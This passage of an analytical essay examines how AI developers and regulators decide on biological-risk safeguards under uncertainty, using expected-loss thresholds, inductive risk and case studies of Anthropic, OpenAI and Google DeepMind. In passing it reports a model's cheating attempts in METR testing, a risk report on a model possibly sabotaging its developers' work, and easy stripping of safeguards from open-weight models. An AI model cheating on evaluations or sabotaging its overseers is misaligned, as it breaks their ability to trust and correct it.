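Murray and colleagues at SaferAI turned this kind of calculation into a general method. They choose a set of attack scenarios and break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI help. Experts then judge how much each number would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark or another test, and simulations combine their answers.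 The result is a statement such as "If a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion."

So far they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, where there are more incidents to learn from. In biology, a calculation that starts from benchmark scores would also require knowing how those scores relate to laboratory success, which is still unknown. Righetti avoids this problem by starting from the result of a hypothetical trial.

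### Objections to the numbers

The most basic objection is that there is no base rate: no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so researchers cannot check a predicted frequency against a real one. Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If the yearly probability were 0.15%, the chance of 30 years without such an epidemic would be about 96%. If it were 1%, the chance would still be 74% (own calculations). The absence of such an epidemic over 30 years therefore barely helps distinguish between Righetti's two estimates.

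*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental difficulty, because the models are meant to prevent the events that would validate them. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its criticism is more credible because several of its authors, including Murray, build such models themselves. It suggests checking parts of a model instead of the whole, for example by comparing the model's assumptions with the results of uplift trials. Active Site's trial could test the assumed success rate of novices, but not their willingness to attack.

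Another objection is that many of the inputs are subjective estimates from experts, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. Some researchers, including Murray and colleagues, have experimented with using AI models in place of scarce experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is circular.

Critics also worry about false precision, since adding detail to a model can make it look more accurate while adding assumptions that nobody can check. Most models treat their inputs as independent, although a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Righetti's calculation shows why this matters. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 if 10% of science graduates could make a virus, and below 33,000 if one in a million of them tried each year, but they would exceed 100,000 if both were true. AI could well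 cause both changes at once, since people may be more willing to try something that has become easier.

Even a correct probability can mislead if it is unclear which event and period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the chance of harm from a single conversation with an AI system may be tiny, while the chance that at least one conversation causes harm during a year is much higher. Righetti's 1% a year is about 10% over a decade (own calculation), which many people would find more alarming.

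Some omissions make the total risk estimate too low. Righetti leaves out larger groups, states and other kinds of weapon, and says his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. Jackson and colleagues think many current risk models probably also give lower bounds, because they cover only a few scenarios. A lower bound can justify a safeguard if it is high enough, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe.

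The usual reply is that decisions without numbers depend on the same assumptions but hide them. A developer that treats a 10-point rise as unacceptable has assumed that enough people would try to misuse the model. If willingness were a hundred times lower than Righetti thinks, the yearly probability in his scenario would be about 0.01% (own calculation), and the safeguard would be much harder to justify on these grounds. Writing the number down lets two officials discover that they disagree about terrorists rather than AI. It also makes mistakes easier to find, as with the mislabelled figures in Righetti's tables.

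This is a good reason to build risk models, but their results are still not accurate enough for every use. An estimate with a range of 0.15% to 13% can help to show whether a danger is closer to a rare industrial accident or to a likely disaster, but it is too imprecise to show that a 10-point rise is unacceptable and a 9-point rise is fine. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models with different assumptions. If these models give different estimates of the total damage but the same safeguard reduces it most in each of them, a developer can still use them to choose between safeguards.

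### Reporting how much is known

Risk scientists partly remedy false precision by stating how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice in a study of hiring tools. Assessors give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure and grade the underlying knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful and open assessment can rest on weak knowledge if the data are poor, so the grade does not measure how well the assessors did their work.

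Righetti's ratings of the evidence come close to this, but anyone who quotes only the $100 billion leaves them out. A fuller statement would include the yearly probability in his scenario, which is between 0.15% and 13%, and explain that knowledge of how many people have the relevant training is strong but knowledge of how many would attempt an attack is weak. It would also show decision-makers where more research could help. Further laboratory trials could improve the estimate of what novices can do. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may have more options than outside researchers for studying willingness to attack.

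## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

A decision-maker can act sensibly on a very uncertain risk estimate if one of the two possible mistakes would do far more harm than the other. Putting a safeguard on a harmless model wastes money and hinders its users, but leaving a dangerous model without one could kill people. The decision-maker can compare these harms to work out how probable the danger must be before the safeguard is worthwhile.

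### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a safeguard costs C a year, whether or not the model is dangerous. A model that has truly crossed the capability threshold causes extra harm of L a year, and the safeguard prevents a share e of that harm. The possible yearly losses are:

| | Model has crossed the threshold | Model has not crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | C + (1 − e)L | C |
| No safeguard | L | 0 |

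Let p be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold. The expected loss is then C + p(1 − e)L with the safeguard and pL without it. The first is smaller when C is less than peL, so the safeguard is worth adding when

p > C / (eL)

Take L as $100 billion, the approximate value of the extra deaths in Righetti's scenario. For illustration, let the safeguard cost $1 billion a year and prevent half the harm. The bar is then 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. If L were ten times smaller, the bar would be 20%.

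The rule depends on the average harm, which is probably higher than Righetti's headline figure. At about 50,000 extra deaths a year, L is about $440 billion and the threshold for acting falls to about 0.5%. If L is the $18 billion implied by the subject experts who reviewed his work, the threshold rises to 11% (own calculations).

None of these figures is close to the 95% that people associate with scientific proof. That convention limits how often researchers report an effect that does not exist, which makes sense when a false finding would mislead other researchers and waiting for more data does little harm. A developer who wanted to be 95% sure of the danger before adding a safeguard would be treating the safeguard as almost as costly as the harm it prevents. In the example, that would be reasonable only if L were about $2.1 billion (own calculation).

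With a 2% bar, a developer needs to be at least 98% sure that the model is below the threshold before leaving the safeguard off. If it were only 95% sure, the remaining 5% chance of danger would justify the safeguard. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger acted as if their bar was low. Who bears the legal burden of proof is a separate question.

### Inductive risk

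Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can never completely verify a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, including 5%.

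Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They only report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who use their results weigh the consequences. On this view, an AI evaluator would report p, and a developer or regulator would choose the bar. This would avoid counting the same concern twice, which happens when a cautious evaluator exaggerates p and a cautious regulator then applies a low bar to it.

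Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that stating a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the more practical answer that scientists make uncertain choices while collecting and classifying data, and the people who later use the results may never hear about those choices.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last round, in 1990, which the paper industry requested, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that count.

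A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which could lead to weak regulation and harm to the public. Classing them all as cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but the livers of rats on the higher doses had other visible damage that revealed their exposure. The higher-dose groups also had the most borderline cases.

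METR's choice of how to count cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol was of the same kind. METR published the results under several scoring rules, so readers could see how much the results depended on that choice. Jeffrey's division of labour is much more workable when evaluators do this. Philosophers still dispute how much the argument from inductive risk establishes, and Dressel examines whether it refutes the ideal of value-free science in principle. The expected-loss rule requires only the weaker claim that the consequences of error should affect how much evidence is enough to act.

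### Error rates in drug approval

A regulator can make two mistakes with a new drug, approving one that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. Clinical trials usually limit the false-positive rate, the chance that an ineffective drug appears to work, to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which false-positive rate would minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. They set the relative harm of each mistake using US data on the burden of each disease.

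For pancreatic cancer, used as the example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. Patients with so little to lose should accept a much higher risk of an ineffective drug for the chance of one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The standard 2.5% was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

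The same reasoning can set the cut-off for an AI uplift trial. Suppose a dangerous effect has a 10% prior probability, and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual one-sided cut-off of 0.05. The cut-off with the lowest expected loss is then about 0.19 if L is $100 billion and about 0.04 if L is $10 billion (own calculations, using a normal approximation). The second figure is close to the conventional 0.05 only by coincidence.

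The parallel is imperfect because researchers can estimate the burden of a disease from many patients, while nobody has observed the AI harm in question. Even in medicine, regulators have not simply replaced fixed error rates with expected losses. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main conclusions of drug trials. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, notes that the first design approach in the draft still calibrates the trial to the false-positive rate.

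### What more evidence is worth

At p = 10% and L = $100 billion, the safeguard is clearly worthwhile, but there is a 90% chance that the developer is paying for it unnecessarily. The expected loss with the safeguard is 1 + 0.1 × 50, or $6 billion a year. With perfect information, the developer would add the safeguard only if the model had crossed the threshold, so the expected loss would be 0.1 × (1 + 50), or $5.1 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $0.9 billion a year, which is the most that any real test could be worth (own calculations).

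Perfect information loses value while the developer waits for it. If a newer model replaces this one after a year and the answer takes nine months, the information is worth only about $0.2 billion. If the developer also leaves the safeguard off during those nine months, the expected preventable harm exceeds the cost of the safeguard by about $3 billion (own calculations). In this example, testing justifies reviewing the safeguard later, but not delaying it.

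A real trial can be wrong, so it is worth less than a perfect one. If its result were available at once, the hypothetical trial with 90% power would be worth about $0.37 billion a year at the usual cut-off and about $0.63 billion at the better cut-off of 0.19 (own calculations). Both amounts are far more than the cost of an uplift study, which SecureBio puts in the millions of dollars.

But a trial has no value for a decision if every possible result leads to the same choice. If the dangerous effect were a doubling of the odds of success, a non-significant result from a trial with as little power as Active Site's would lower p from 10% to only about 7%. A developer with a 2% bar would therefore keep the safeguard whatever the trial found. A non-significant result would bring p below 2% only if the trial had at least about 83% power (own calculations).

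Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single cut-off with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the higher one, and test only in between, where the result could change the decision.

For the hypothetical trial with 90% power and the usual cut-off, the two limits are about 0.1% and 16% (own calculations, ignoring the cost of the trial). If p is below 0.1%, even a significant result would keep p below the 2% bar. If p is above 16%, even a non-significant result would keep p above it, so the developer should add the safeguard without waiting for this trial.

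### Decisions that cannot be undone

The example so far assumes that the developer can reverse its decision. This is largely true of a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers, though users keep any dangerous advice they have already received. Publishing a model's weights is a much bigger commitment, because the developer cannot recall them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap.

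Suppose that published weights would stay in use for five years and that users could remove the safeguard completely. If the model has crossed the threshold, publishing it would allow $50 billion a year in harm that the safeguard would have prevented, or $250 billion in total. Suppose also that holding the weights back for a year of testing would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile if p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, is above about 0.4%, compared with 2% for a safeguard on a hosted model. These are our own calculations, and they assume that the test gives a clear answer and nobody else publishes a similar model.

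The last assumption matters a great deal because a safeguard on one model prevents less harm if a would-be attacker can easily switch to another. Guerra's team also found that the open-weight models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models. If e is 10% instead of 50%, the bar for the hosted model rises from 2% to 10%. Each developer could then reasonably conclude that its own safeguard achieves little, even if safeguards on all the models would achieve a lot.

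Delay can also do irreversible harm. If restrictions slow the discovery of a treatment, some patients will die before it arrives. Reversibility is therefore a reason for caution only when releasing the model would close off more options than waiting would.

### Objections to the rule

One objection is that a large enough L can justify almost anything. RAND built its biosecurity strategy around events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, as Guerra confirms in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). She puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so an event ten times that size would kill about 70 million people. At $8.75 million per life, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would pay for itself even if it lowered the yearly probability of such an event by only two in a million (own calculation), a change too small for anyone to measure. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend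 Against AI-Designed Viruses* criticises the use of extreme claims about AI-designed viruses to justify destabilising measures, such as bombing data centres.

The rule does not support such measures, because C has to include the risk of starting a war. But this reply does not help with a moderately expensive safeguard whose only support is a tiny probability of an enormous harm. For that case, decision-makers should compare the safeguard with other uses of the same money rather than with doing nothing. If spending $1 billion on disease surveillance would prevent more deaths, the safeguard is the wrong choice even though it passes the test. They should also ask for evidence that the safeguard works, because when L is huge, even a badly supported guess at e can seem enough to justify it.

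Critics can also object that C usually covers only what the developer pays and leaves out the value of legitimate research that is lost. Knowledge that could help an attacker can also help someone develop a vaccine. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, and that Anthropic does not offer such research abilities for general access in its most capable model. If a safeguard cost $1 billion to run and another $9 billion a year in lost research, the bar in the example would rise from 2% to 20% (own calculation). The rule would still hold, but a calculation based only on the developer's expenses would set the bar ten times too low.

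The opposite distortion arises because the developer pays for the safeguard while the public suffers most of the harm. If the developer expected to bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its own threshold for acting would be 40% (own calculation). A company and a regulator could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

People can also adjust estimates to fit the answer they want. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, describes how new staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency reassessed the data on formaldehyde after the Reagan administration took office. They erased the highest risk estimates, gave less weight to the rat studies that had found an effect, and gave more weight to the human studies that had not.

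An official could do the same with the expected-loss rule by choosing a convenient L. Even without bad faith, as Righetti notes, experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Publishing C, e and L before the test results would make later changes visible. Calculating the value of L at which the decision changes also helps. At p = 10%, the safeguard is worthwhile if L is above $20 billion (own calculation), so people who estimate L at $50 billion and at $500 billion would make the same decision. The reviewers' figure of $18 billion is just below that threshold, so anyone who accepts it would face a close decision.

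These replies make the rule more useful but don't supply the missing numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question which decision methods can handle deployment trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

### Safety margins and graded measures

A developer can protect itself against measurement error by adding safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a 10-point rise in novices' success would be dangerous. With a trial about as precise as Active Site's, the measured rise would have to be below roughly 1.6 points for the confidence interval to exclude 10 (own calculation). The developer would need an even wider margin if it expected the model to improve before the next test, for example through better tools.

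In toxicology, regulators have often looked for a dose below which a chemical has no effect. Douglas points out that a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so a dose that appears harmless may have effects the study was too small to find. Researchers usually space doses a factor of ten apart, so without a margin, a missed effect can make the supposedly safe dose at least ten times too high.

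A margin also leads developers to restrict more models that are harmless. Its size should therefore depend on the same consequences as the bar, and a margin chosen by habit is no better justified than the conventional 5% significance level.

With graded measures, the decision doesn't depend entirely on one cut-off. In the illustration below, L is again $100 billion and the costs and effects are assumed. The last column compares the first measure with no measure, and each later measure with the one above it (own calculations).

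| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $0.05 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
| Monitoring and filters | $1 billion | 50% | 2.4% |
| Access for vetted users only | $10 billion | 80% | 30% |

A rough estimate of p is often good enough to make a decision. A developer who thinks p is about 10% would use monitoring and filters, and would do the same at 5% or 25%. When p is close to a cut-off, a wrong choice also adds little expected loss, because the two options are nearly equal there. With the original safeguard and its 2% cut-off, leaving it off costs an expected $0.5 billion a year more than using it if p is 3%, but $4 billion more if p is 10% (own calculations).

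Restricting access to vetted users would be worthwhile at a lower probability of harm if it did less damage to research. Guerra argues for managed access instead of blanket prohibitions, with clear rules about who counts as a legitimate user. She points to human genome data, which researchers can use under controls that protect people's privacy. She told Axios that tiered access could similarly reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. The approach depends on good vetting, since strict rules could exclude capable researchers at lesser-known institutions and loose ones could admit an attacker.

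### Steps that are useful whatever the answer

Some measures are worth taking even if AI turns out to give novices little help. Faster outbreak detection also saves lives in natural epidemics, which offsets part of its cost. If surveillance cost $1 billion a year and saved $0.8 billion in natural outbreaks, its net cost would be $0.2 billion. If it also prevented half the harm in the example, it would be worthwhile when p exceeded 0.4%, instead of 2%. If the savings from natural outbreaks exceeded the full cost, it would be worthwhile at any value of p (own calculations).

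RAND (2026) designed a strategy of nine measures to be "robust across a range of future possibilities". Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, with steps such as safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands customer and product screening for materials that could go into a weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

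The measures differ partly because the attackers differ. An individual with few resources may give up if he cannot get the information or materials. A state programme can work around such barriers, but a high chance of being identified may deter it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of the RAND report, adds that an attacker may spread his activity over several AI models and suppliers. The activity on each would then give only an ambiguous signal, so detection depends on someone combining the information.

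Several imperfect layers of defense can together give strong protection. If four independent layers each stopped half of all attacks, only about 6% would get through (own calculation). But an attacker skilled enough to defeat one layer may also be good at defeating the others, so the real figure would probably be higher.

Other proposals overlap with RAND's. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes disease surveillance, enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks before companies synthesise DNA. A War on the Rocks article treats the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses as the foundation of defence against AI-assisted pandemics. The article rejects the most extreme predictions about AI, so the case for such defences does not depend on accepting them.

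However, not all nine of RAND's measures are useful in every case. Screening customers is useful even if AI models give no dangerous help, because it also hinders attackers who do not use a model. Monitoring conversations with the models does little good in that case, so measures like it still have to pass the expected-loss test. RAND also cautions that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A government that waits for undeniable evidence before starting on the slow ones would face the danger without them for years.

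## What have AI developers done when results near a threshold were unclear?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter biological safeguards to a new model without concluding that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. Google DeepMind also took precautions when one of its models came close to a threshold. These safeguards were practical to implement. Anthropic has judged its models to be below higher thresholds, where safeguards are much harder to build, and in February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development.

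The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' frameworks have converged on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold for biology. The Forum considers a threshold based on the level of risk itself hard to apply reliably because risk estimates are so uncertain.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

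To keep a notably more capable model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it had identified the main ways people could misuse the model, and that tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model than its testers had, and to forecast how far results might improve before the next tests. Otherwise ASL-3 applied, and Anthropic warned in a footnote that it could apply for a long time to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

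The policy defined "sufficiently far away" only loosely, as meaning that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely available methods for improving models advanced surprisingly fast. An earlier version had mentioned a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 it had found it could not predict such buffers with confidence.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to fail this test. In a planning trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

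The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Under Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more meant significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan still had critical failures, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

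The statistics support this caution. Anthropic reports ±13 percentage points for both averages. If this is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95% margin of error, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4 (own calculations, normal approximation). Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable effect.

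The trial also could not have shown significant risk by Anthropic's own standard; it could only rule that risk out or leave the question open. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 (own calculation). Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups, the highest possible value was 0.75.

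Other tests gave mixed results. The virology scores below count the model's performance over five attempts at a long computer-based task.

| Test | Anthropic's levels | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to control group | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below threshold under 50%, above it over 80% | 55% | 83% |
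| Long virology task 2 | Below threshold under 50%, above it over 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 exceeded the upper level on one virology task but did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons questions, on which earlier Claude models had scored 18. Anthropic considers that question set unreliable because people grade the answers. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models over three days, reported substantially greater risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

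Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. The planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The decision was reasonable because Sonnet 4 had improved on its predecessor much less than Opus 4 had, but a score in the middle zone cannot by itself show that a model is below the threshold.

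Anthropic also had reasons besides the test results for switching to ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary, and to start improving them through use. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

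Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the launch of Opus 4 the first real test of Anthropic's policy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* questioned whether the evaluations supported the decision. They showed that Anthropic could not rule out the danger, which was all its policy required, but they would not have supported a claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI also found that models had quickly reached near-maximum scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk. Because those benchmarks can no longer be used to rule out danger in any leading model, the policy would have required ASL-3 for more and more models even if none of them was dangerous.

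### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

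OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no definitive evidence of this ability. On several tests the system was no better than its predecessors or was still below experts:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did not beat earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory methods, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42%.
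- On questions about practical know-how, all the models beat the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of experts. None beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources. On ten such questions from World Class Biology, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. On the other hand, ChatGPT agent apparently changed during testing and began to answer after a single short step, which lowered its scores on two other benchmarks.

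OpenAI also asked seven experts to use a version of the model without safeguards for three to five hours each. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience the most. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience. The threshold concerns novices, so this was evidence of danger from a somewhat different group. The laboratory trial Active Site was running that summer later showed how much trouble novices had.

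OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, so several improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. Suppose a test can detect only differences of five points or more, and each new model improves by two points. A developer that compares each model only with the one before will never detect a change, although five releases add up to ten points (own illustration). Comparing every new model with the same earlier model would solve this problem.

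The argument explains why OpenAI had to act at some point, but not why it acted in July 2025. OpenAI could have reasoned the same way about o3, which it released in April. When a model's ability rises gradually and the tests are imprecise, any starting date is partly arbitrary, and starting a few months early has little downside if the safeguard requires few resources. In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI's choice as the kind of precaution other developers should adopt. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, in nearly the same words.

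### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models that may reach the critical level before their next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, which usually includes safeguards. If they decide the model is still far from that level, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

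In 2025, Google took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems. The Decoder reported that the model may have reached the alert threshold for the first level of CBRN uplift, which concerns significant help to attackers with few resources. Reaching the alert threshold is an early warning, less serious than crossing the critical level, so Google could respond to an unclear result without claiming to know that the model was dangerous.

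The warning's reliability depends on the risk analysis behind it. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from CBRN misuse "highly uncertain" because there are few past cases or experiments to learn from. The company used the estimates mainly to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its critical levels to the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026, it added a second kind of threshold, "Tracked Capability Levels", including a level for CBRN, to cover significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. A model that reaches a tracked level needs safeguards in proportion to the risk, and one that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company therefore has more options than treating a model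 as either safe or critically dangerous.

The latest public verdict came in July 2026, when Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company had not yet reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development and said it would not launch a model at that level without suitable safeguards. It is unclear from her statement whether any model has reached the lower, tracked level. A search found no safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September.

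Google DeepMind also leaves itself considerable room for judgement and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do, so one developer's weak protection can justify weaker protection elsewhere. Its framework also says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers use them. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

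### Anthropic's new policy

By February 2026, Anthropic had kept the ASL-3 safeguards for nine months and improved them. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In several cases, a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company remained unsure whether the model had passed it.

When results fell in the "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic's policy required it to assume that its model had passed the threshold. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it would have clear evidence to persuade governments and competitors to adopt similar safeguards, but its own doubts weakened that case. It had supported Active Site's laboratory trial to get stronger evidence, but found the results ambiguous.

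Anthropic also said it rewrote its policy because the political climate had turned against regulation and safety had gained little attention from the US federal government. Another reason was that it expected the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for a single company to provide. Its example was RAND's highest security standard for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND describes that standard as "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies.

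Version 3 of the policy therefore separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how the models' abilities, possible attacks and safeguards relate to each other, and estimates the overall risk. Some reports will need outside review, although Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require it. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

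Anthropic firmly promised in its earlier policy that, if a model needed ASL-3 security the company could not yet provide, it would not train an equally or more capable model until it could. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. This does not replace the earlier promise, because a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

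Critics can read the change as Anthropic removing a limit just before it became a burden. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, but the new policy no longer requires one then. Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic also sets the new goals and grades its own progress towards them.

Earlier changes had already drawn similar criticism, as in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it lowered the standard's requirements shortly before they first applied.

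Anthropic says in its defence that it chose to admit the difficulty before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and defined the remaining levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. A promise that a company cannot keep gives the public little protection, and a company that expects to break it has a reason to report that its models are below the threshold. The Risk Reports also give outsiders more to examine than a simple statement of whether a model has passed a threshold. They are useful even when nobody can tell whether it has, because they cover the level of risk directly.

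Both readings have some support, but the ambiguity does not by itself justify dropping the pledge. The old policy already specified what to do when test results were unclear, and Anthropic followed it in 2025. The stronger reason for dropping the pledge is that uncertainty about a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause alone until it had the next set of safeguards, while competitors continued. Whether it should have accepted that risk depends on how dangerous its models are and on whether a pause by one company would reduce the total risk. The tests cannot settle either question.

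In the same month, Anthropic made a related decision about AI research instead of biology. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of a junior researcher at the company, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. The policy would have required something close to this if the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic took much of the precaution without having to settle whether it had.

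### Verdicts in 2026

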